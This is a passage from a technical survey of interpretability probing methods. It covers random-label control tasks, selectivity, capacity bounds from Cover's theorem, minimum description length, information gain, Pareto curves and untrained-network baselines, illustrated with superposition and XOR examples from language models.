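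In both Pythia models, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint for two properties: the length of a word's grammatical link and the word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. Both depend more on context than on the word itself, so they are harder for a probe to predict than a random label assigned to the word. Selectivity for both still rose steadily during training, so a negative value does not by itself mean that the model has no information about syntax.

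### How a linear probe memorises random labels

Superposition makes this kind of memorising possible even when the vocabulary is much larger than the layer. Suppose that a layer with d dimensions stores the identity of each of V word types along its own random direction, w_t, of length 1. Each type also has a random label, y_t, which is +1 or −1. The simplest probe adds up all the directions, each with the sign of its label:

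v = Σ_t y_t w_t

When the network processes word s, the probe's output is

v · w_s = y_s + Σ_{t≠s} y_t (w_t · w_s)

The first term is the right answer. The rest is cross-talk from the other V − 1 words. As in the thousand-dimensional example, the contributions add up like random noise, here with a standard deviation of √((V − 1)/d). The probe makes a mistake only if the cross-talk has the opposite sign to the label and is larger than 1. If the cross-talk is roughly normal,

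accuracy = Φ(√(d / (V − 1)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a layer with 1,024 dimensions, this gives:

| Word types | Accuracy of the sum probe | Chance that some linear probe labels every type correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 63% | practically 0% |

The network never stored these labels, yet a probe that only adds up vectors gets 84% of them right for 1,000 words. This can happen without superposition, because a layer with 1,024 dimensions has room for 1,000 orthogonal directions, and with those the sum probe would make no mistakes. With 10,000 words, the identities have to overlap, and the probe still scores 13 points above chance.

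The last column comes from a theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965. A fitted probe can adjust its weights to the overlaps between directions, so it does better than the plain sum. Cover counted how many of the 2^V possible ways of labelling V points a linear classifier without a constant can reproduce. If every set of d points is linearly independent, as random directions are, the number is

C(V, d) = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} (V−1 choose k)

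Dividing by 2^V gives the share of labellings that a linear probe can reproduce without error. This share equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in V − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 when V is at most d, and exactly one half when V = 2d. It falls sharply around V = 2d. With 1,024 dimensions, a linear probe can reproduce 99.97% of labellings of 1,900 words, half of those of 2,048 words, and 0.06% of those of 2,200 words. (The constant b adds the equivalent of one dimension.) A fitted probe can usually memorise arbitrary two-way labels for about twice as many words as the layer has dimensions.

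Beyond that number, the probe still memorises, but imperfectly. For 10,000 words, fitting the probe by least squares adds less than one percentage point to the sum probe's 63%, though other linear probes can do better.

Real text differs from this model in ways that can raise or lower accuracy on the control task. A few hundred common words make up a large part of any text, and training gives them more weight, so accuracy over tokens can be much higher than accuracy over types. But activations also carry information about context, which is noise for a task that depends only on the word.

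Context can lower the sum probe's accuracy substantially. Suppose word identity accounts for only a quarter of the squared length of each activation, and context, pointing in random directions, accounts for the rest. If each word appears in enough training sentences for the context to average out, the probe's accuracy on 1,000 words is about Φ(0.5 · √(d/V)), or 69%, compared with 84% without context.

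Now suppose these are two layers of one network, and a probe for a two-valued grammatical property is 95% accurate on both. Selectivity is 11 points on the first layer and 26 on the second, although the property is equally easy to read from either. The whole difference comes from how strongly each layer marks word identity. A similar effect may explain the reversal between ELMo's layers, but nobody has shown that it does.

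Low selectivity can therefore mean that the layer stores both word identities and the target property. It shows that the probe could have memorised, but not that it did, or that the target property is missing from the layer.

Control accuracy is much easier to interpret when comparing different probes on the same activations. The linear probe and the MLP in the 2019 experiment use the same ELMo layer, so the gap between their control accuracies (71.2 and 92.8) must come from the probes and their training. When the probe stays the same and the layer changes, the gap comes from the activations, so subtracting it corrects for differences in the activations rather than the probe's capacity.

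Barez and colleagues rightly say that low selectivity leaves open whether a representation encodes the target property. But they go too far in saying, as is now usual, that high selectivity shows that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". A layer that encodes word identity only weakly will produce high selectivity for almost any property that a probe can read from it. Using random labels also doesn't distinguish a probe that reads the target from one that reads another feature that tends to occur with it.

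### Labels that recur and labels that do not

Many researchers, including Barez and colleagues, describe control tasks only as assigning random labels to inputs. Researchers have interpreted this in two ways, which test different things. Hewitt and Liang's version draws one label per identity, so "dogs" has the same label in training and in testing. The other version draws a label separately for each example or shuffles labels across examples, so two occurrences of "dogs" may have different labels.

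When each example gets its own random label, the training labels contain no information about the test labels, so expected held-out accuracy is at chance for every probe, even one with unlimited memory. A powerful probe may fit all the random labels in its training set, but this only affects its training accuracy. Subtracting the control score therefore just subtracts a constant that the researcher could have calculated beforehand.

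*Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) ran a control of this kind on five variants of a vision-language model. The probes predicted the correct answer, A, B, C or D, to 191 multiple-choice questions about images. For the control, each question was given a random letter, and the five-fold cross-validation was repeated, with each probe tested on questions it had not been trained on. Because each question appears only once, the expected control score is 25% for any probe, whatever its capacity, although the paper says that above-chance accuracy on the control would come from the probe's capacity.

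The reported selectivity is more than 25 points for all five variants at the point where the model produces its answer. Some of this can reflect label imbalance, because the random letters were uniform and the real ones were not. A was the right answer to 71 questions, B to 70, C to 27 and D to 23, so always answering A scores 37.2%. The weakest variant's probe scored 48.7%, which is more than 25 points above its control but only 11.5 points above always answering A.

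Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, trained probes to recognise statements by particular political parties. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.99 with the real labels and about 0.33 with shuffled ones. A probe that always gives the same answer scores 0.33 on a balanced two-class test. The result supports their conclusion that the probe's success depends on a real link between activations and parties, but it provides no evidence about how many statements the probe could have memorised.

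*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels within each fold and leaves the test labels unchanged. It describes the control as a check on whether the score could come from label balance or the fitting procedure, which is a more modest but good purpose. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a significance test, since it shows how often the same procedure reaches the real score by chance. With N shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 shuffles.

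Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both kinds of randomisation on the same probes. They took activations from each step of a model's written-out reasoning and copied them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. The probe predicted from each activation whether the model would then answer correctly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836.

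Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well using position alone. The first control gives each position a fixed random label, which the probe can memorise if it can distinguish positions. Its AUROC was 0.615. The second control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual questions. Its AUROC was 0.552.

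The first control measures how well the probe could memorise labels by position, and the second measures how much it would gain by doing so on this task. The second is more useful for ruling out the shortcut. Its AUROC of 0.552 is far below the probe's 0.836, so position explains little of the probe's success. The choice of control can change the sign of selectivity. On one task with another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, selectivity was −0.021 against the first control and 0.042 against the second, although the probe there was hardly better than chance.

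A lookup table provides the same check for words. In a test of subject-verb agreement, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports that predicting each sentence's label from the last word before the verb was 84.7% accurate, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common label. A probe accuracy of 85% on this test would therefore not be evidence of anything beyond the identity of that word, regardless of the probe's selectivity.

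### Choosing the unit, the labels and the number of draws

A control task assigns random labels to whatever unit recurs between the training and test data and could stand in for the real label. This unit is usually the word type when the task labels individual words, and it is the entity when the task concerns facts about people or places.

Suppose a researcher has 20 sentences about each of 500 people and trains a probe on a 1,024-dimensional layer to predict whether the person was born before 1900. If the researcher splits the data by sentence, every person is likely to appear in both halves. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe can fit any labeling of the 500 people if the layer stores their identities along independent directions. A control with one random label per person might therefore reach nearly 100%, which would show that the probe can score well by memorizing each person's label.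 Assigning a random label to each sentence instead would keep the control at 50% and make the real score look impressive.

When the labels in a sequence depend on one another, it may make sense to shuffle whole sequences. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) did this, and its control scored no better than expected from position alone.

Splitting the data differently can remove the need for a control task. In the example, the researcher could test the probe only on people who are not in the training set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this with words. Its probes count how often a given letter occurs in a word, and no test word appears in training, so memorised counts do not help. A probe can still use properties that new words share with old ones, such as length, since longer words tend to contain more of any letter.

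A researcher who splits the data this way should not also subtract a per-identity control, because the control is then impossible to learn and its score can distort the result. This happened on five of the Pythia study's tasks, which were regressions scored by R² with no overlap between training and test items. The control R² was negative throughout, so selectivity came out higher than the probe's R² on the real task. For example, if the probe's R² is 0.60 and the control's is −0.05, selectivity is 0.65.

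The control task needs the same class balance as the real task because uneven labels are easier to guess. Drawing each word type's label from the real tag distribution doesn't guarantee this. "The" makes up roughly one in twenty words of English text, so whichever tag it receives becomes common in the control task. In the GPT-2 experiment, the most common tag covered 12.58% of the real test data but only 6.58% of the control data. Reporting the majority-class score for both tasks shows such differences.

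The label set and the accuracy measure also matter. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could read an object's colour from six language models, and counted a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the probe's top ten. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by ranking colours first regardless of the object. On one Llama model, the probe scored 0.824 on the real labels and 0.882 on the control. The control scores matched or beat the real ones on all six models, which was a good reason to reject all six apparent successes. It is much weaker evidence that the activations lack colour information, because when random labels already score 0.88, real information can't raise the score much.

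Differences in the labels also make it hard to compare selectivity between studies. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) used an MLP to probe RoBERTa for parts of speech. They found 96% accuracy on the real task and 63% on the control, and considered the selectivity of 33 in line with accepted probes. That selectivity is far above the 4.5 for the MLP on ELMo, but their task had 17 tags instead of 45 and their random labels ignored the real tag frequencies.

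They also stopped training the control probe after as many updates as the real probe had needed. Memorising a label for every word may well take longer than learning a general rule, so some of the 33 points could reflect a control probe that had not finished learning. Equal training is a defensible choice if the researcher wants to know what the probe could have memorised in the time it had. To find out how much it can memorise at all, the control probe should train until its score stops improving. (Measures based on description length take the effort of learning into account more directly.)

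A single set of random labels is rarely enough, especially for small datasets. With 191 questions and four equally likely letters, chance alone gives the control score a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The selectivities that Zhang and colleagues report imply a control score below 24% for one probe and about 32% or more for another, although the expected score is 25% for both. Averaging over ten independent sets of labels would reduce the standard deviation to about 1 point. For word-type controls, new draws also change the labels of the most common words, which can have a disproportionate effect on the score.

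Papers should report accuracy on both tasks, with the spread over draws, not only the difference. A selectivity of 26 could come from scores of 97 and 71 or from 60 and 34, which would support very different conclusions. Zhang and colleagues give only the difference, so readers have to work backwards to find how much their control scores varied. In the comparison of ELMo's layers, the second layer is slightly worse on the real task and much worse for memorising words, so it would look better for parts of speech if only the selectivities were reported.

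## Measuring how easily a property is read, beyond accuracy

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one learns a simple rule from a hundred labels and the other needs a large network and a million labels. Selectivity accounts for this difference only indirectly, by subtracting the accuracy a probe can reach by memorising. Several measures proposed in 2020 are designed to quantify the probe complexity or data required, or replace accuracy with an amount of information.

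### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as a problem of sending labels. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label that the probe confidently predicts correctly takes almost no bits, a label given a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a confident mistake takes many. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

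The online code does this without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the type of probe, the random seed and the training procedure, and then:

1. Alice sends the first block of labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice encodes the next block with this probe, and Bob decodes it with his identical copy.
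4. They train a new probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

If t_s is the number of labels sent by the end of block s, and θ_s is the probe trained on them, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{s=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θ_s}(labels of block s+1 | their activations)

Suppose there are 1,000 binary labels. The first 100 take one bit each to encode. If the probe trained on them encodes the other 900 at an average of 0.2 bits each, the total is 100 + 180 = 280 bits.

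On a second layer, the probe learns more slowly. The next 100 labels take 0.8 bits each to encode, the following 200 take 0.5, and only the last 600 take 0.2. The total is 100 + 80 + 100 + 120 = 400 bits. The final probes are equally good, so accuracy might show no difference, but encoding the labels takes 120 more bits on the second layer.

A common way to estimate the probe's share of the total is to subtract the number of bits needed to encode all the labels with the final probe. If the totals are 280 and 400 bits and the final probe's encoding takes 200 bits in both cases, the probe's shares are 80 and 200 bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this share as the area under the learning curve and above its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the estimate useful but not rigorous.

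The online code takes little compute. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data, which requires ten probes. Because the blocks roughly double in size, the ten probes together train on about as many examples as one probe on the full dataset. However, the result can depend on the order of the labels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that uses the online code to score explanations of model behaviour, averages over ten reshuffles.

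Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which charges for the weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here α is a distribution over weights agreed in advance, β is the fitted distribution, and KL measures how far β is from α, in bits. This method requires a special probe and longer training, but it removes unnecessary neurons from the probe. A probe trained on ELMo's first layer kept 55 and 35 neurons in the probe's last two layers when predicting parts of speech, and 272 and 260 when predicting random labels.

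The table shows their main comparison with control tasks, which uses ELMo and an MLP with two hidden layers. Layer 0 contains word vectors without context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Online code: real (kilobits) | Online code: control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, selectivity is −2.6, although the random labels take 75% more bits than the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of them and description length in none. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 also changed with the random seed. Layer 1 was more accurate with one seed (97.48 against 97.31) and less accurate with another (97.38 against 97.48), but it consistently had the shorter description length.

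This is good evidence that description length is more stable, but a stable ranking of layers can still be wrong. In the table, selectivity favours layer 2 and description length favours layer 1, and nobody knows the true order. The control code also grows from layer to layer, probably because word identity becomes harder to read. Subtracting one code length from the other would therefore have the same problem as comparing selectivity across layers.

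*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) checked an online code against synthetic fine-tuning data that contained a known amount of information, from 4 to 512 bits. The estimates were in the right order but 1.1 to 3.5 times too large, so comparing code lengths is safer than reading them as absolute amounts.

Description length does not fix a badly designed control either. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a time series model, replaces the labels with uniformly random ones, on the assumption that a selective probe will not compress them. But the online code, like held-out accuracy, scores only labels the probe has not yet seen, so giving each example its own random label again does not test whether the probe memorises.

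(*Description length* has another meaning in work on sparse autoencoders. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) counts the bits needed to transmit an activation, not a label.)

### Information gain and the data-processing argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

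H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations R are known. The difference is the information R carries about T. A probe's cross-entropy, the average negative log₂ probability it assigns to the correct label on new data, cannot be lower than H(T | R) in expectation. Subtracting it from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex, which is the opposite of choosing a probe for its selectivity. They also asked why a measure should penalise memorising, since people who know a language have memorised many words.

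Instead of random labels, they used a control function c, which removes some information from the activations. For example, it may replace each activation with a fixed vector for the word, so that the context is lost. The gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

and the difference between two probes' cross-entropies estimates it. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT, a language model from 2018, left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and one on fastText word vectors, which ignore context, left 0.39. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T). Each estimate used the best of 50 probes, so a single gain required training about 100.

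They argue that a perfect version of this measurement would reveal nothing about the network. The network computes its activations R from the sentence S, and by the data-processing inequality, this computation cannot add information about the label T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations determine the sentence, and the two quantities are equal. A perfect probe would then measure only how much the sentence reveals about the label. The gain would measure how much context helps determine a word's part of speech, which is a property of English rather than of BERT.

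BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and its estimated gain in Turkish was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because c(R) contains no information that R does not. The estimate was negative because the probes were imperfect and the information was harder to extract from BERT. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues took this as a reason to define ease of extraction properly, but left that to others.

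Small gains also need error bars. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to test whether a model had seen benchmark questions in training, and subtracted an estimated baseline. This baseline estimate varied more than the null distribution used for the test. Including that variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the most direct reply to the data-processing argument. They restrict the decoder to a set V of allowed models:

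I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V is the lowest expected loss per label that any model in V can achieve. Encrypted messages contain all the information in the original text, but a reader who cannot break the code can use none of it. Decrypting them creates usable information without adding mutual information. Similarly, a network's layers can make information usable by a linear probe without adding mutual information.

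The neuron h = f₁ − 2f₂ from earlier shows how much mutual information and usable information can differ. In that sample, f₁ was present in half of the inputs and h determined it completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but the usable information for a linear probe is 0. This distinction seems to me to fully answer the claim that probing is pointless, but the result now depends on V, so researchers have to justify their choice.

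The data-processing inequality still has a practical use, as an upper limit on what a probe could score. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places a probe's R² between a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then changed the data so that the quantity he was probing became harder to infer. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U, the share of the range between floor and ceiling that the probe reached, therefore went from 78% to 82%. The network was recovering about the same share of what was available, so the lower R² did not indicate a worse representation. Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly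 because he had generated the data. On real text the ceiling has to be estimated, and setting it too low inflates U.

### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that random labels and control functions amount to nearly the same thing. They split a probe's cross-entropy into three parts:

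cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The KL term measures how far the probe's predictions q are from the true probabilities p. A low cross-entropy can therefore come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, so Hewitt and Liang are right to distinguish the two.

Zhu and Rudzicz subtract the real task's cross-entropy from the control's. For both kinds of control, the error in the resulting estimate is the KL term for the real task minus the KL term for the control, apart from constants. This error is small if the probe fits both tasks about equally well, but nobody can calculate either term.

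The argument assumes that the activations carry no information about the control labels. This is false for a word-type control, because the activations identify the word and the word determines its label. The error doesn't affect comparisons between probes on the same activations, since the omitted information is the same for every probe, but it does affect comparisons between layers or networks, where that information changes, as the drop in control accuracy on a randomised GPT-2 suggests.

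Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment gives much weaker support than they claim for agreement between selectivity and information gain. They trained probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 settings and ranked them by each criterion. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They say the criteria "highly agree" because these values are similar to the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion, which are also below 0.2. The better conclusion is that switching from accuracy to cross-entropy changes the ranking of probes a great deal. They do not report the correlation between the cross-entropy versions of selectivity and information gain, which is the one their theory is about.

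### Accuracy-complexity curves

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pareto Probing* that choosing a single probe decides the result in advance. A researcher who cares only about accuracy is just building the best possible tagger. If the researcher cares only about simplicity, the best representation identifies each word and nothing else, because word identity is the easiest property for a simple probe to use. Looking up each word's label in a dictionary was already 86% accurate for English parts of speech.

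They therefore train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises the curve, although they advise against reporting it alone. They measured complexity in several ways:

- **Nuclear norm:** the sum of the singular values of the probe's weight matrix, which a penalty during training keeps small.
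- **Rank:** the number of independent directions that the weight matrix can use.
- **Memorisation:** the probe's accuracy on its own training set after the labels have been shuffled across tokens. A second version also shuffles the words.

The memorisation measure uses training accuracy, so it avoids the problem with giving every example its own random label and then testing on new examples.

Each curve required training 50 probes, and the memorisation measure required retraining each one on shuffled data. On parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and plain word identities beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, measured by the nuclear norm. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attributed this to the task being too easy. On full dependency parsing, where the probe must recover a sentence's whole grammatical tree, the English hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText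 and 0.32 for word identities.

A curve shows how the choice of probe affects the result, but the result also depends on the complexity measure. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues object similarly to the variational code because a researcher can favour some probes by choosing a different α.

### What overlap does to these measures

Superposition barely affects exact mutual information. In the earlier example with 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, different sets of features almost certainly produce different activations. Without a residual or rounding, the activations therefore determine every feature, and H(T | R) is 0. But a probe along the target's direction leaves about 0.21 bits of uncertainty per label on a balanced sample, all of it from cross-talk. With 4,000 dimensions, it leaves about 0.003 bits.

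Cross-talk also increases the number of labels a probe needs. Take a simple probe whose weights are the difference between the average activations with and without the feature. With n balanced training examples, k active features and m dimensions, its accuracy is roughly

Φ(½ · √(m / (k(1 + 4k/n))))

With k = 100, the probe needs about 770 examples to reach 90% accuracy in 1,000 dimensions, but only about 80 in 4,000. This count is similar to what *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) calls ε sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach a chosen loss. The online code would also be longer in 1,000 dimensions than in 4,000.

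Some complexity measures also depend on overlap. In the earlier example with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), avoiding cross-talk made the probe's weight vector 25% longer. The nuclear norm of a single-output probe is the length of that vector, so it also rises by 25%, while the probe's rank stays at 1. The nuclear norm also depends on the scale of the activations, since halving them all doubles the weights needed for the same output.

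An average can hide interference that occurs only when rare combinations of features are present. In the earlier example of two features on one neuron, a linear probe needs about 0.025 bits per label on average, compared with 0.286 without the activations. But when both features are present, a case that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls simultaneous interference, it needs about 8.5 bits per label. Reporting code length separately for those inputs would show this failure.

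None of these measures shows why a probe's loss is high. A loss that settles at 0.2 bits per label could come from cross-talk like that in the 1,000-dimensional example, from about 3% of the labels being wrong, or from a badly fitted probe that is always right but never gives the right answer a probability above 87%. Checking the labels and trying other probes on the same activations can help rule out the last two explanations. Even if both are ruled out, the cause may be that the target is stored nonlinearly, without any interference from other features.

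Nobody appears to have tested description length, information gain or Pareto curves on a network whose superposed features are known. Elhage and colleagues listed a statistical test for superposition as an open question in 2022. Synthetic data like that of Barin-Pacela and colleagues would be a good place to start, because a researcher could change how much the features overlap while keeping the labels and the probe the same.

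## Comparing with untrained networks and random features

Unlike a random-label control, which changes the task, an untrained-network baseline changes the network. The researcher fits the same kind of probe, for the same task, to a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the probe does nearly as well on the random network, the original network's training can have added little to the probe's score.

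Resetting the weights to random values removes everything the network learned, but the network still receives the same words or pixels and has the same width, nonlinear functions and connections between positions in a text. Different words still produce different activations, so a probe can learn to tell the words apart.

Other baselines reset the network only partly. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix destroys what they encode but keeps their typical sizes. Resetting only some layers keeps what the others learned, as in the version of ELMo with trained word vectors below untrained layers. These baselines can give very different scores, so researchers should report which one they used.

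### The first results

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) brought this baseline into the study of syntax, although they credit Conneau and colleagues with using it earlier on sentence vectors. They probed LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time. Some were trained on tasks such as translation and language modelling, and others had random weights. The probes were MLPs with 1,000 hidden units, and the table shows their accuracy on part-of-speech tagging.

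| Share of labelled sentences used | Most common tag for each word | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

The trained network beats the untrained one by only 3.2 points when the probe has all the labels, but by 20.3 points when it has 1% of them. With 1% of the labels, the untrained network also does worse than looking up each word's most common tag. A single gap is therefore not very informative unless the paper also reports how many labels the probe had.

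Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorising combinations of neighbouring words. To test this, they trained probes to identify a word a few positions away, and the probes on untrained LSTMs did better than those on any trained one. The trained networks carried less information about nearby words, but probes on them still tagged more accurately, which is good evidence that their advantage did not come from memorised words.

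The baseline also affects comparisons between layers. Part-of-speech probes on translation models had scored higher on the first layer than on the second, but so did probes on the untrained LSTM, with 93.8 on the first layer and 90.3 on the second. To claim that training put a property in a particular layer, a researcher needs the untrained score for each layer.

### Running the comparison fairly

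The two networks should share an architecture, and the probes should use the same layer, input position and data split. But researchers should choose the penalty on the probe's weights separately for each network.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that the gap between trained and untrained networks can depend heavily on how strongly the probe is regularized. They probed DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabeled images, for the positions of objects in cartoon scenes. They used ridge regression, which adds α times the squared length of the weight vector to the probe's loss. With α = 1 for both networks, R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for the one with random weights. When they chose α by cross-validation within each training set, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66, so the gap fell from 0.55 to 0.25.

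The fixed penalty was unfair to the random networks because their activations had 14 to 29 times less total variance. With 20 times less variance, a probe's weights need 20 times the squared length to produce the same output, so the same α acts like a penalty 20 times as strong.

A random network is also only one draw, so one seed is not enough. Kutluozen and colleagues used five for their main model. Networks with batch normalisation store averages of their activations during training, and recomputing those averages on the test images would let the "untrained" network learn something from the data. Kutluozen and colleagues left the averages at their starting values for ResNet-50, an older vision network, and excluded that model from their overall counts.

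### Why random features make so much readable

Each neuron in a random layer computes some arbitrary function ψ of the input x. Let ω stand for a neuron's random weights, and suppose that the target z is an average over all the neurons one could draw, each multiplied by a suitable number β:

z(x) = E[β(ω) · ψ_ω(x)]

A layer with m neurons is a sample of m draws. If the probe gives neuron i the weight β(ωᵢ)/m, the probe's output is a sample average, which gets closer to z as m grows. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of this result in which the expected squared error is at most K²R²/m, provided that no neuron's output exceeds K in absolute value and the average of β² is at most R².

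R is small for targets that vary smoothly and large for targets that depend on fine detail (relative to the functions that the random neurons compute). If KR = 1, 100 neurons are enough to reduce the expected squared error to 0.01, but if KR = 10, it may take 10,000. The theorem guarantees that a good probe exists, but not that a few labels are enough to find it. This fits the LSTM results, where the untrained network did well only with plenty of labels.

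In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove a result about how many neurons a layer needs before a linear readout can tell, for every pair of features that are each either present or absent, whether both are present. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a follow-up on the same problem, suggests treating the readout as a stand-in for a linear probe or for later layers of the network.

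The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, which outputs ReLU(f_a + f_b − 1). A thousand features would then need 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues show that a random layer can do it with far fewer:

1. Draw a random weight from a normal distribution for every combination of a neuron and a feature. Each neuron adds up the weights of the features present and applies a ReLU to the sum.
2. To read the pair a and b, give a neuron the readout weight +1 if its own weights for a and b have the same sign, and −1 if they have opposite signs.
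3. Add up the weighted outputs and rescale the total so that it averages 1 when both features are present.

When both are present, their contributions reinforce each other in the same-sign neurons and partly cancel in the others. The ReLU keeps large positive sums and sets negative ones to 0, so the same-sign neurons have higher outputs on average and the total is positive. When b is absent, the sign of its weight is unrelated to the neuron's output, so the +1s and −1s cancel on average. Without the ReLU, the total would average 0 in every case.

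The remaining error is sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√m if the number of active features stays fixed. Large errors become rare so quickly that the width only has to grow as a power of log d to cover every pair of d features. Hänni and colleagues also prove a version in which the input features are already in superposition, although overlap between their directions then adds to the error.

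The constants matter here too. The next table shows results from a normal approximation to this construction, averaged over random draws of the layer. The layer has 5,120 neurons, and the test is balanced with a cut-off of 0.5.

| Features present at once | Standard deviation of the readout | Accuracy for one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | practically 100% |
| 10 | 0.38 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.9 | 55% |

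A simple readout of an untrained layer can detect whether two particular features occur together, but it is nearly useless once 100 features are active. A fitted probe could do better because it can correct for some of the noise.

### Can language models represent every XOR?

The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is present. It follows from the AND, since

XOR = f_a + f_b − 2 · (f_a AND f_b)

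If a probe can read each of the three terms to within ε, another probe can read the XOR to within 4ε. Hänni and colleagues suggest that their result could explain why linear probes can read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models, as Marks observed in 2024.

The experiment used true and false statements about the locations of cities, and their negations. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Linear probes on a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B could classify almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained a negation, but not both. There is no obvious reason for a language model to compute this. If the model stored only the two features, each along its own direction, a linear probe could classify at most three of the four combinations correctly.

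If models represented the XORs of all their features, linear probes should generalise badly. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on Alice's statements, where "true" has the same labels as "true XOR said by Bob". If both directions were equally prominent, the probe would point halfway between them. On Bob's statements the two contributions would cancel, leaving accuracy at 50%. But a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's. The number of XORs would also be implausibly large, since 20 features have more than a million, counting combinations of any size.

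One proposed explanation is interference. A network computes many features with the same neurons and attention heads, so it may write feature a slightly differently when b is also present. In the notation used so far, the activations become

h = f_a w_a + f_b w_b + f_a f_b u

where u is a small vector. A probe that reads u can recover the AND and therefore the XOR, although the network never computed either on purpose. This would also explain why truth probes generalise. If u is small, the XOR accounts for little of the variance, and a probe will mostly rely on the larger directions. In the city experiment, negation dominated the first principal component (the direction of greatest variance) and the speaker's name the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards.

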